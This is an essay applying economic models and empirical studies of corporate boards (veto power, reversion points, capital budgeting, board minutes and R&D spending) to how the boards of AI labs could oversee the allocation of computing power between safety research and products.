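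These results don't count against audits or compliance checks. When the danger is embezzlement, everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, and Aghion and Tirole point out that closer monitoring then makes people behave better. The trade-off arises when nobody yet knows which project is best and somebody has to find out, and choosing among research programmes is a clear case.

Urgency also shifts real authority to the executive. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation uses up much of the time it has to earn money, so the superior checks less and approves more. Directors who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to approve them for lack of time. A lab that believes its rivals are a few months behind would give its board little time to investigate a large training run.

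Measuring results well has a similar effect. An executive whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to find and propose profitable projects, and the superior has less reason to check them. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. By that logic, the directors of an AI lab should leave products largely alone and spend their time on safety research.

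A larger board would not necessarily know more, because each director has a stronger reason to leave the reading to the others as the board grows. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) show in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey of the research, that a group's total effort may rise or fall as it grows, depending on how steeply the burden of effort rises for each member. They see this as a general weakness of theory about boards, since a definite prediction may come from the assumptions rather than from facts about companies.

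When a mission is hard to measure, the model's most doubtful assumption is that investigation can reveal exactly what each project is worth. If the mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone, two directors could read everything about a proposed training run and still disagree about whether it serves that mission. More effort may therefore raise E only to a modest ceiling, within the range where involvement does the least good. The model also treats α as known, but the trustees of a mission body may be unable to reliably tell 0.5 from 0.9. An executive with α = 0.5 has a strong incentive to look like one with α = 0.9, because the board would then ask fewer questions.

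The basic model also assumes that the executive's preferred project never harms the board, so the board can safely approve it blindly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the candidate projects would harm the board. An uninformed board can still demand evidence that rules that project out before approving anything. This is probably the paper's most useful point for a mission body, because directors who could not design a training run could still insist on proof that it is not dangerous. The evidence must be what economists call hard information, meaning that the board can verify it. An assurance that the model seems well behaved does not qualify, though the results of a standard test may.

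### A veto and what happens after a refusal

The board in that model can impose its own choice once it knows enough, which is more than Fama and Jensen's ratifying board normally does. The opposite case is a board that knows what it wants but can only approve or refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this case for American local referendums, in which officials propose a budget and voters accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance, called the reversion point.

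In Oregon, the reversion point for a school district was roughly an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. In some districts that was close to nothing. Voters there would have to choose between an inflated school budget and almost no funding, so Romer and Rosenthal predict that districts with a low base would spend more than similar districts with a high one. The 1978 paper has no data to test this prediction, but the reasoning is not specific to schools.

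Suppose a lab's board wants 20% of computing power to go to alignment research and the chief executive wants 8%. If the board refuses his proposed budget, last year's split, which gave alignment 5%, stays in force. The chief executive proposes 8%. The directors think this is far too low, but they accept it because refusing would leave alignment with even less. The chief executive therefore gets exactly the allocation he wanted.

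Now change only the reversion point, to 15%. The board would turn down 8%, since refusing gets it 15%. The chief executive can do no better than offer 15%. (School officials in the original model want more spending than the voters and this chief executive wants less than the board, but the reasoning is the same in mirror image.) If the board dislikes overshooting its target as much as undershooting it, other reversion points give these results:

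| Alignment's share after a refusal | Shares the board would accept | What the chief executive proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 35% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% to 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% only | 20% |
| 30% | 10% to 30% | 10% |

In the last row, a very generous reversion point surprisingly helps the chief executive, because the directors now want to avoid it too. A veto is strong when the reversion point is close to what the board wants. If the board can amend the proposal, it writes in 20% and the reversion point no longer matters.

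These results assume that there is one vote, that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, that each side has a single ideal share and likes other shares less the further they are from it, and that the board approves when it is indifferent. They also assume that a refusal brings back the reversion point. Relaxing these assumptions sometimes helps the board. A chief executive who is unsure how the directors will vote may offer 10% to be safe. Directors who expect to vote again next year may refuse 8% now to get a better offer later, if they can tolerate a year at 5%.

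Choosing directors is the main power that most mission bodies have, but in this model it has little effect unless the new directors can also amend the budget or change what follows a refusal. With the reversion point at 5%, a board that wants 10% and a board that wants 40% both end up with 8%. Replacing directors who want 6% with directors who want 20% only raises the result from 7% to 8%.

The wording of the reversion rule could therefore matter more than the directors' convictions. Suppose alignment research had 15% of a lab's chips last year and the lab has since tripled its chips. The reversion point is 15% if a refusal preserves last year's share, but 5% if it preserves last year's number of chips. Delaware law doesn't require a corporation to have an annual budget, so it doesn't determine which rule applies.

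Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson about zero-base budgeting, under which agencies must justify each programme's whole budget afresh or the programme gets nothing. They thought this reform, which was meant to restrain spending, might increase the power of the agencies that drew up the budgets, because legislators would approve almost anything to avoid having no programme at all. A board that required its alignment team's budget to be justified from zero every year would give the chief executive the same advantage.

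A veto works much better for stopping something than for getting more of it. If the directors would prefer no release to the release of an undertested model, they lose nothing by refusing, and executives must offer enough testing to change their minds. One example is the power of a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit to delay releases. But when a lab does too little safety research, refusing its budget does not produce more.

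Delaware law lets directors amend whatever they like, which raises the question of why any board would accept the weaker power to only approve or refuse. The best answer I can see from combining these models is that a board with a right to amend still has to know what to change. Directors who raised the alignment team's share to 20% might find that it had good experiments for only 12%. This is a weaker reason not to amend the split among programmes, because that takes much less specific knowledge than choosing experiments. A board that sees only one option, which seems to be the normal case, could also ask for budgets at 8%, 14% and 20% with the likely results of each. That would give it some of the benefit of amending without having to draft anything.

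When the aim is a mission, the veto model leaves out the difference between the share of computing power set aside for it and the good that share does. Everyone in the model knows what 15% means. In a lab, somebody has to decide what counts as alignment research, and work that makes a product follow instructions better might count as both alignment research and product development. A chief executive forced to offer 15% could reach it partly by relabelling product work.

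### Why executives withhold information

A board could try to avoid these problems by learning more, but much of its information comes from the people it supervises. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to let the executive give the board information that makes its investigation easier. Doing so helps the executive only if β is greater than e, because the executive gets βb once the board knows the answer and expects eb if the board stays ignorant. In the earlier example, where e is 0.8, the executive would help the board only if β were above 0.8. An executive who disagrees with the board therefore withholds information, even though the board most needs to hear from such an executive.

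Adams and Ferreira (2005; final version 2007) add a reason for the chief executive to share information with the board. Boards advise as well as monitor, and their advice is better if the chief executive has been frank. But frankness also makes the board a more effective monitor, and an independent board monitors harder. A chief executive facing such a board may therefore prefer to withhold information and go without the better advice, so shareholders can sometimes be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

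The evidence on this point is thin. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, a survey, found that directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice. This fits the model, but it could also be that quiet people describe themselves as monitors. By contrast, the model in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) implies that powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do. It also implies that chief executives may protect their position by choosing complex projects, which widen their information advantage. An outsider could not easily detect this at a frontier AI lab, because the research is complex whatever anyone's motives are.

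Trading frankness for advice works only if the directors have advice that the chief executive wants. A former finance chief, for example, can help with a bond issue. A director appointed by a trust for her commitment to the mission may be the tougher monitor on safety but have little to offer on the questions that worry the chief executive most, so she could end up hearing less than the other directors do. It would help if she were also an expert on safety, or if researchers could report to her directly, as a faculty senate reports to a university's trustees. But even a candid chief executive cannot tell her how much a project advances the mission if nobody in the lab knows.

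### Spending limits and audits

Most allocation happens below the board, where a head office divides money among managers who all want more. Only the manager knows how productive the money would be. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, explain common budgeting procedures as a response to this problem. Head office sets a spending limit and lets the manager ask for more, but a request may trigger an audit. The chance of an audit discourages managers from asking without a good reason, so head office doesn't have to pay to investigate everyone.

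The drawback is that some teams get the wrong amount. Suppose a research team has a limit of 1,000 chips. In a poor year its ideas justify only 600, but it uses all 1,000 because nobody checks. In a good year its ideas justify 1,500, and it asks for more. Head office grants the 1,500 if it investigates and a compromise, say 1,200, if it does not. Harris and Raviv's model produces this pattern in general, with too much investment when capital is unproductive and too little when it is productive. A board that sees a brilliant team short of chips has therefore not necessarily found a mistake.

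*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the idea to decisions made over time. Under certain conditions, the best scheme gives the manager an account that head office tops up regularly. The manager pays for small projects from this account without asking, while head office audits projects above a certain size and pays for them separately. An AI lab's board could copy this by guaranteeing the alignment team a regular supply of chips and reserving the largest training runs for its own review. The directors would then set limits and thresholds, which they can do without understanding each experiment.

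*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) presents a model in which a higher level leaves more of the allocation to the level below when proposals are expensive to check. This resembles Fama and Jensen's point about specific knowledge, but delegation works in the model because the lower level wants nearly the same things as the higher one. Research at an AI lab is expensive to check, which favours delegation, but a mission body does not know whether the lab's executives want nearly the same things as it does.

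In these models, an audit is worth paying for because it reveals a project's true productivity. Auditors at a lab could confirm that the alignment team used its 1,200 chips and ran the experiments it had promised, but not how much those experiments reduced the risk from future systems. The budgeting procedures therefore control padding and diversion reasonably well, but do much less to direct money to where the mission needs it.

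### How chief executives gain influence over the board

The models so far all treat the directors' outlook as given. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), ask where it comes from. In their model, the chief executive runs the company for a period and the directors judge her ability from the results. They may replace her if the results are poor. Good results make her hard to replace, and she bargains with the directors over her pay and who will fill vacant seats. The board then decides whether to spend effort learning more about her ability.

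A successful chief executive prefers directors who will not look too closely, since any new information might lead them to dismiss her. The directors would like to stay as vigilant as they are, but they give way because a board already at its preferred level of vigilance loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it. If the loss is the square of the distance, a move of 0.1 produces a loss of only 0.01, while raising her pay by 0.1 costs the full 0.1. So the directors concede some independence to save on salary, and successful chief executives end up with more accommodating boards. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017) notes that one should then expect to find talented chief executives working under less independent boards, without either having caused harm.

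Some data support the bargaining models. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary followed companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and then falls over the executive's tenure, more steeply after good performance. Their other results suggest that bargaining models miss something important. The studies that Adams and colleagues review mostly agree that boards become less independent as chief executives gain bargaining power, although one found no significant link between independence and the chief executive's time in the job. Adams and colleagues also describe a model by Vincent Warther in which each director privately forms a view of management, and one who criticizes it and turns out to be in the minority may lose the seat. In that model, a board can approve a proposal that several of its members privately doubt.

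A mission body that fills board vacancies itself should weaken this process, because the chief executive no longer negotiates appointments with the sitting directors. But she still has bargaining power to the extent that she seems better than anyone who might replace her. Trustees who consult her about candidates, or who fear that investors and researchers would follow her if she left, are also bargaining with her. They will judge her mainly by what they can see, so if revenue triples while harm to the mission goes unnoticed, the model implies that she will look more valuable and that the next directors will be easier on her.

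## What minutes, interviews and field studies show

The models of a board that can only approve or refuse depend on an assumption about what happens in boardrooms, and companies almost never let outsiders check it. The best exception comes from Israel, where Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, analysed the minutes of eleven companies in which the state held a large stake. (Weisbach also helped devise the model in which successful chief executives bargain for more accommodating boards.)

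### A year in eleven boardrooms

The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year per company between 2007 and 2009. They record what each person said, with the sensitive passages left in. Israeli law defines these boards' duties more specifically than Delaware law defines those of directors. The boards must determine the budget and the long-term programme, choose the chief executive and monitor his or her work. The chief executive cannot be a director but attended nearly every meeting.

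Schwartz-Ziv coded all 4,758 pages by hand, dividing them into 2,459 items. For each item she noted the subject, whether the board decided anything or only heard an update, whether it saw more than one option, whether it asked for more information, and whether its vote matched management's proposal. She also noted whether the board took a minor initiative (changing a proposal slightly, such as approving a lease but revising some details) or a major one (helping define what the company would do). She classed every subject as supervisory (such as audits and financial reports) or managerial (such as budgets and investments).

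About two-thirds of the items before the boards were supervisory, and management presented a single option 99% of the time. The directors disagreed with the chief executive in only 2.5% of cases. But they asked for more information on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from management's proposal at least once.

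Some of these figures differ between versions. The abstract of Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's working paper (2011) gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the body of the paper that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The published abstract has the correct figure, 2.5%. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a digest from NBER, the research organisation that issued the working paper, counts nine companies instead of eleven. More importantly, one passage of the working paper reports 1,422 updates and 1,037 decisions, which makes updates appear more common. The paper's own breakdown of votes adds up to 1,422 decisions, so the two labels are probably swapped.

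About a quarter of those decisions were formalities, such as approving the previous minutes. Leaving them out raises the rate of disagreement only to about 3.1%. The boards departed from management's proposal in roughly two of 192 votes on business matters and roughly ten of 221 votes on financial matters, which include the budget.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how items are labeled. Contracts and purchases count as supervisory, although deciding what to buy is one way of allocating money. Moving those 319 items to the managerial category would cut the supervisory share of all items from 69% to 56%. The finding that boards see only one option is more reliable because coding it requires much less judgment.

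The working paper also breaks down the boards' activity by subject. The percentages below pool all eleven companies, whereas the averages above for requests and initiatives weight each company equally.

| Subject | Items | Board asked for more information | Board took an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 106 | 17% | 9% |
| Investment and finance | 118 | 8% | 8% |
| Business projects | 174 | 14% | 9% |
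| Strategy | 15 | 27% | 20% |
| Contracts and purchases | 319 | 14% | 9% |
| Audit | 273 | 26% | 16% |
| Appointing or firing executives | 68 | 0% | 37% |
| All subjects | 2,459 | 11% | 9% |

About a sixth of the items concerned budgets, investments, projects or strategy. The boards took an initiative on 9% of these items, the same rate as on everything else. They were far more active in choosing executives. They also took more initiatives of every kind when the company had no chief executive, and the odds of an initiative were nearly twice as high. This is close to the division that Fama and Jensen predicted.

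The board asked for information or took an initiative less often when outside directors made up a larger share of the directors at a meeting, a result that is awkward for advocates of independent boards. The insiders here were employees of the company or of the government, and they may have known enough to ask.

### Cars, budgets and a new partner

Counting items gives a vote on the whole budget the same weight as a vote on last month's minutes, so the episodes behind the numbers matter. One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the board informed during the negotiations, chose the new partner and reported the choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Anyone can have an informed opinion about company cars, and the directors of another company spent two meetings on which employees should get one,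 and what kind, before writing a new policy.

Two of the boards thought their chief executive's proposed annual budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts, some of which the directors specified during the meeting. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget verged on a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his version. In terms of the veto model, he had changed the consequence of a refusal from a smaller budget to a possible search for his successor.

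Directors sometimes asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted to hear which one management preferred. One board faced a real choice between two sets of accounting assumptions that would change the financial reports dramatically. It refused to choose, told the parties to agree among themselves, and decided only after several months of deadlock. A board that asked for three versions of a research budget might therefore hand the choice back to the chief executive.

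The low rate of disagreement doesn't show how much power the directors had. They may have approved whatever they were given, or the chief executive may have proposed only what they would approve. The minutes don't show which happened when the bargaining took place before the meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that they cannot see what happens outside the boardroom, though they believe that most of a board's work is done inside it. The votes also understate disagreement within meetings, because directors often argued against a proposal and then voted with the majority.

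Minutes are also a poor guide to what managers don't tell the board. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, drawing on interviews, describe a company whose operating figures deteriorated so badly that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the directors. The formal models predict this kind of withholding.

State ownership could bias the results in several ways. Ministers appointed the directors, whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance or their own. Most directors received no pay beyond a fee of $185 to $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The state owned nine of the eleven companies outright, so those boards had no share price to judge management by. A ministry might also have settled large questions directly with the chief executive and left the board to record the result, although that is conjecture.

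Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach defend their study by arguing that the directors took their duty to the company seriously and that interviews at listed American companies give a similar picture. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because they also suspect that directors exaggerate their contribution in interviews. The state's involvement partly helps in applying the findings to mission-controlled labs, because a ministry that appoints directors but does not run the company is in roughly the same position as a mission body. The analogy is loose, however, since Israeli law required these companies to operate on business considerations, as private firms do.

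Italian rules require a listed company to publish the minutes when its board votes on a matter that could move the share price. For *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, Bonini and Lagasio (2022) collected 884 sets of these minutes from 2004 to 2016. They found short discussions and, as in the Israeli study, very little dissent. They suggest that either the meetings are not very effective or directors take some decisions elsewhere, and they doubt that boards are much of a counterweight to executives. Their sample has the opposite weakness from the Israeli one, since it covers only important matters and the participants could expect the public to read the minutes. Because both studies found little dissent, state ownership is a less likely explanation for it.

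### What directors told interviewers

Interviews can cover conversations that minutes leave out, but they rely on people to describe their own importance. *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy* (Hendry and Kiel, 2004) reviews three decades of research and describes a shift from pessimism to optimism about boards.

Mace's 1971 study gives the bleakest account of boards. The 50 directors he interviewed, from medium-sized and large American corporations, said boards affected strategy only in a crisis and otherwise followed the chief executive. Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver's *Pawns or Potentates* (1989) gives a more favorable account. It found that American directors mainly advised the chief executive on options management had developed and seldom started anything themselves. One director complained that boards gave too little thought to where the company was going.

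British research from the following decade is more favourable to boards. McNulty and Pettigrew (1999), in *Strategist on the Board*, interviewed 108 directors of large companies and concluded that part-time directors do more than ratify the decisions of all-powerful executives. All the boards accepted or rejected finished proposals, or sent them back for changes. Some also influenced proposals earlier, because executives consulted them while drafting or left out what they expected the board to dislike. A minority continuously influenced how the company made strategy by setting the terms of the debate, telling management how to develop its plans and monitoring the results.

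Philip Stiles and Bernard Taylor reached a similar view in *Boards at Work* (2001), based on four case studies and interviews with 51 directors of British public companies. The boards defined what business the company was in, reviewed proposals and often changed them through advice, and encouraged managers to be enterprising, but they did not formulate strategy. They also selected directors, above all the chief executive.

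The pessimists and the optimists disagree less than their tone suggests. None of the four studies found that part-time directors regularly initiate projects. McNulty and Pettigrew found exceptions at companies that were in crisis, performing badly or formerly owned by the state, and Mace had already made an exception for crises. They disagree about whether to call a board influential when executives trim a proposal to please it, because that influence shows in the drafting but not in the vote.

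The second view seems right in principle, since a veto can work without anyone using it, but it is hard to verify. An executive who dropped a plan for other reasons may find it convenient to say the board would have rejected it, and a director has a strong motive to believe this.

Even the favourable evidence covers only a narrow set of decisions. Hendry and Kiel explain that McNulty and Pettigrew took strategy to mean proposals for large investments such as acquisitions, joint ventures, mergers and the sale of a business. A board that helps shape an acquisition may still have no influence on how the company divides its researchers among projects.

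Questionnaires are even harder to interpret, because "strategy" can mean many things. In surveys of American and European companies from the early 1990s, boards spent a median of 25% of their meeting time on strategy. In the Israeli minutes, fewer than 1% of the items concerned it. Part of the gap arises because the surveys measured time, while the Israeli study counted items, so a two-hour discussion counted the same as a two-minute one. The Israeli study also counted as strategy only plans that covered the whole company, or a major activity, over several years.

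Respondents can underrate their boards too. In *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, Henke (1986) studied more than 225 American firms. Most of the chairmen indicated that their boards took no part in strategic planning, but Henke found that in practice they did. Later surveys suggest that directors would like a larger part. According to figures collected by Tapestry Networks (2015), a firm that brings directors together to compare notes, 62% wanted to spend more time on strategy, and almost 20% wanted to spend much more. This is decent evidence that directors feel short of time for strategy, but it doesn't show whether they would use the extra hours to reallocate resources.

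### How projects reach the top

Directors rarely start projects, and they may have little choice left by the time a project reaches them. In the classic study, *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School traced four investment projects through a large, diversified American company. He found that people lower in the company had made most of the choices before the top executives saw anything. Finance textbooks, by contrast, described top executives ranking the available projects by expected return and funding the best.

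A project typically began with someone close to the work, such as a plant or product manager who saw that orders would soon exceed capacity. That person worked out what a new plant should make, how large it should be and what it would cost. Bower called this stage "definition". The project then needed a sponsor, usually the general manager of a division, who had to decide whether to risk their reputation on it. Bower called this "impetus". General managers built their careers on backing projects that worked, so they dropped doubtful proposals early and pushed the others hard. Top management approved nearly every project with strong backing, because it lacked the knowledge to redo the analysis and was judging the sponsor as much as the project.

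Top management did control what Bower called the structural context, meaning how the company divided itself into units, what it measured and what it rewarded. Managers whose bonuses depend on this year's profit will define and sponsor different projects from managers whose bonuses depend on growth. This gave top management power over allocation that a list of approved projects would not show.

Spending limits were a weaker control. In one story from Bower's book, a division asked head office for money to build a large chimney. An executive who went to see what the chimney was for found a complete new plant. The local managers had paid for it through many small orders, each below the $50,000 they could spend without permission, and the chimney was the one item they could not split. If an AI lab's board reviews only training runs above a certain size, it should expect a number of runs just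 below that size.

Four projects at one industrial company in the 1960s are a small base for a general theory. Factories also differ from computing power, because a company is stuck with a plant once it has built it, while a lab can move chips between teams in an afternoon. Approval at the top should therefore do even less to determine how resources are used in a lab than it did in Bower's company, because people can undo the approved split of computing power without asking for new money.

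### How Intel left the memory business

*Fading Memories* (1994), by the Stanford management professor Robert Burgelman, uses interviews with Intel's managers and internal records to describe how the company came to abandon DRAM, the main type of memory chip. Intel began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips, and by 1974 it had more than 80% of the world DRAM market. Microprocessors started as a sideline. Japanese manufacturers then drove memory prices down, and by 1984 Intel had little more than 1% of the DRAM market, and DRAMs brought in about 5% of its revenue. Yet its leaders still thought of Intel as a memory company and did not decide to abandon DRAMs until 1985.

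By then Intel's factories had largely switched from memory chips to microprocessors. Intel made several kinds of chip in the same plants, and its planners allocated capacity by a simple rule that favoured the product with the highest margin per silicon wafer. As memory prices fell, the planners gave more and more wafers to microprocessors, without having to argue that Intel should change its business. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later wrote that only one of its eight chip factories was still making memory chips when the company decided to leave that market.

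Research spending shifted much more slowly. About a third of it still went to memory chips when they had almost disappeared from sales. The planners' rule could not be applied to research, because experiments have no profit margin.

Intel's later success makes this a flattering story for middle managers, and people interviewed after the event may remember more foresight than they had. The rule involved no foresight, and would have shifted factory capacity in the same way if the market for memory chips had been about to recover. But it is hard to dispute that a long series of routine assignments changed the split of capacity and that top management ratified the change afterwards. This complicates the picture in which each level of allocation limits the one below.

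The same thing could happen at an AI lab. If its planners gave chips to whatever earned the most revenue per hour of computing, they would gradually move capacity from safety research to products without a vote. A board that wanted to prevent this would have to ask about the allocation rule, which might never appear in the annual plan. The case also suggests that directors who cannot judge experiments may still be able to judge a rule, and changing it would affect thousands of decisions they will never see.

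### What chief executives delegate

Chief executives also share or delegate many of these decisions. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs around the world for *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (2015). Chief executives delegated acquisitions least. They were more willing to share or delegate decisions about borrowing, dividends, investment and the division of capital among business units, especially in large or complex companies. They delegated less when they knew a great deal about a project, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

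When dividing capital, the respondents relied on standard estimates of a project's value, but they also considered the divisional manager's reputation and senior management's gut feeling. This is close to what Bower had seen 45 years earlier. The survey measured delegation by chief executives, not by boards, so it bears only indirectly on directors. Chief executives delegate acquisitions least, and McNulty and Pettigrew found that directors also take part in those decisions. When a chief executive delegates the division of capital, the board is at least two steps removed from the person who decides.

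### Why budgets change so little

An organization's budget usually looks a lot like the previous year's. Political scientists first noticed this in government. Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky studied 56 American civilian agencies for *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966) and found that simple rules described most of their budgets. An agency asked for a roughly constant percentage of what it had received the year before, and Congress granted a roughly constant percentage of the request.

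Companies show a similar pattern. Stephen Hall, Dan Lovallo and Reinier Musters examined more than 1,600 American companies over fifteen years for *How to Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (2012). The correlation between the capital a business unit received in one year and in the next averaged 0.92, and for a third of the units it was 0.99. McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on reallocating capital, published the article in one of its own journals. But large divisions need more capital than small ones every year, which alone produces a high correlation, and a small unit could double its budget without changing the figure much. Even so, few companies can have rethought their allocation from scratch each year.

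Lovallo, David Bardolet and Craig Fox offer a partial explanation in *Corporate Capital Allocation* (2011). Both company accounts and experiments showed that managers tend towards giving every division an equal share. The amount a business receives therefore depends partly on how many divisions the company is split into. If this holds for computing power, a lab might increase safety research's share just by making it a separate division instead of a team within research.

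Inertia also affects how to interpret a board's approval. Directors who approve a plan much like last year's have made a much smaller decision than the sums involved suggest. Last year's split may matter even when no rule restores it after the board refuses a plan, since everyone starts from it. Inertia can protect a mission as well as obstruct it. A research programme that already has a fifth of the chips may keep them for years out of habit, unless a planner's rule is moving them elsewhere unnoticed.

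### The levels that boards reached

The clearest cases of directors acting on allocation concern total spending. Both of the Israeli boards that wanted a smaller budget were trying to cut overall spending, and one succeeded. Even in the Israeli sample, the boards of eleven companies dealt with only 106 budget items in a year, fewer than ten per company, and took an initiative on about one in ten of them.

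Directors dealt with how money was divided among programmes mainly when they considered single large projects, such as an acquisition or a major investment, and usually after management had settled on a proposal. The British interviews suggest that some boards influence these projects while managers are still drafting the proposals. None of these studies found a board that regularly compared programmes and moved money from one to another.

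The studies show almost no board involvement in the daily assignment of people and equipment, apart from personnel matters and individual contracts. The Israeli directors who rewrote the policy on company cars went into more detail than those who learned of a new strategic partner from an update. Boards can evidently deal with details, and they seem to pick the ones they understand. Directors' technical knowledge therefore matters more at an AI lab than a formal line between oversight and management would suggest. A board with two or three people who understood training runs might well take up chip allocation as readily as the Israeli directors took up the car policy.

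## What statistical studies show about boards and research spending

Minutes and interviews miss some of a board's influence, because executives may drop proposals they expect the directors to dislike. Statistical comparisons can in principle detect this influence. If boards affect allocation, companies with different boards should spend money differently, even if nobody argued about it in a meeting. Economists have made many such comparisons, mostly using listed companies' research and development (R&D) spending and patents, but it is hard to tell whether the board caused the spending.

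### Companies choose their boards

Suppose a drug company spends 20% of its revenue on research and has four of its own executives on the board, while a supermarket chain spends nothing on research and has one. Across these two companies, the share of revenue spent on research is almost seven percentage points higher for each extra executive on the board, but adding executives to the supermarket's board would not give it anything to research. The drug company may have more insiders because it does research, which outsiders find hard to judge.

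Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause itself results from the company's circumstances. It is the main theme of the survey by Adams and colleagues, who imagine one firm with a large board and poor results and another with a small board and good results. Each may already have the best board for its situation, in which case the first firm would do even worse if it copied the second. Accounting for endogeneity can change a study's results. David Yermack reported in 1996 that companies with smaller boards had higher market values relative to their assets. But when Jeffrey Coles and colleagues allowed for companies' different needs, they found that value rose with board size at highly diversified or heavily indebted companies.

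Researchers rarely see what directors do, so they usually measure the share of outside directors, whose main job is elsewhere, or of independent directors, who also have no significant ties to the company. A study of "strong boards" is therefore usually a study of boards with a high share of these directors.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying rules that force companies to change their boards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq issued rules in 2003 that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under these rules, only independent directors could sit on the audit committee, the compensation committee and the nominating committee, which proposes new directors. Many companies already complied, so researchers can compare them with the companies that had to change.

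Suppose research spending rises from 5% to 6% of revenue at the companies the rule forced to change, and from 4% to 4.8% at those it did not. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 0.2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a boom. It assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

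Researchers have many board reforms to study. By 2023, nearly all of the top 50 stock markets had minimum requirements for independent boards or committees, according to Guo and Wang's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). But *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes clean evidence on the average effect of such requirements as limited and contested.

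### Insiders, outsiders and the research budget

Agency theory gives some reason to expect that outside directors will favour research. Shareholders who own many stocks can absorb the loss from a failed project at one company, but a manager whose career depends on that company may prefer something safer. Directors who represent shareholders should therefore push for more risk.

*Effects of Board and Ownership Structure on Corporate R&D Strategy* (1991), by Barry Baysinger, Rita Kosnik and Thomas Turk, found that large American companies with a higher share of insiders on the board spent more on R&D. Charles Hill and Scott Snell had reported a similar pattern in 1988. One explanation is that insiders understand the projects. Outsiders who cannot follow the science have to judge executives by their profits, and research spending reduces the current year's profit.

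Share trading provides independent evidence that outside directors know something about their companies, but less than the executives on their boards. Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza compared the two groups' trades in their own companies' shares. As Adams and colleagues recount, both groups earned abnormally high profits, but the executives earned more.

Insiders' better knowledge could explain the link between insiders on the board and R&D, but so could the way companies choose their boards, as in the drug company example. The 1991 study compared companies that had largely picked their own directors, so it does not show whether insiders protected the research budget or companies with large research budgets wanted insiders.

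Studies of forced changes do not support the early result, and they also disagree with each other. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) found that companies in 40 countries invested more in R&D after board reforms. Rules on independent boards and independent audit committees had the largest effects, and the increase was greatest in high-tech industries and health care. *Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) found no significant change in R&D spending after American companies switched to independent boards.

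Both results could be right. About three-quarters of the American companies in one large sample already had a majority of independent directors in 2001, so the reform may have had less to change there than in some other countries. The international result is odd, though, because an audit committee has no obvious role in choosing research projects. If its independence raises R&D, it probably does so indirectly, for example by leading investors to trust the accounts and supply money more cheaply. Governments may also have changed other rules at about the same time.

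*Corporate governance and innovation*, a review of the wider literature by Asensio-López, Cabeza-García and González-Álvarez, found no consensus. It would be unwise to predict whether replacing two executives on a lab's board with two outsiders would raise or lower its total research spending.

### When directors spend their time on monitoring

The number of independent directors may matter less than what they do. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, tried to measure what directors do through their committee work. They classed a board as monitoring intensively if a majority of its independent directors each served on at least two of the audit, compensation and nominating committees. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American share index, between 1998 and 2006.

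Intensive boards were better at those committees' work. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak financial results, they paid less excess compensation, and their companies' reported earnings were more reliable. But their companies also made worse acquisitions, took longer to complete them, spent less on R&D, and obtained lower-quality patents. On balance, investors valued these companies less, and the loss of value was greatest at companies that particularly needed their directors' advice.

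Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive will take strategic risks only if the board seems supportive, and that one who expects suspicion will choose routine projects with fairly safe results. This is close to the idea in Adams and Ferreira's model that a strict board may make the chief executive less frank with it, but here the board's attitude also affects which projects the chief executive chooses.

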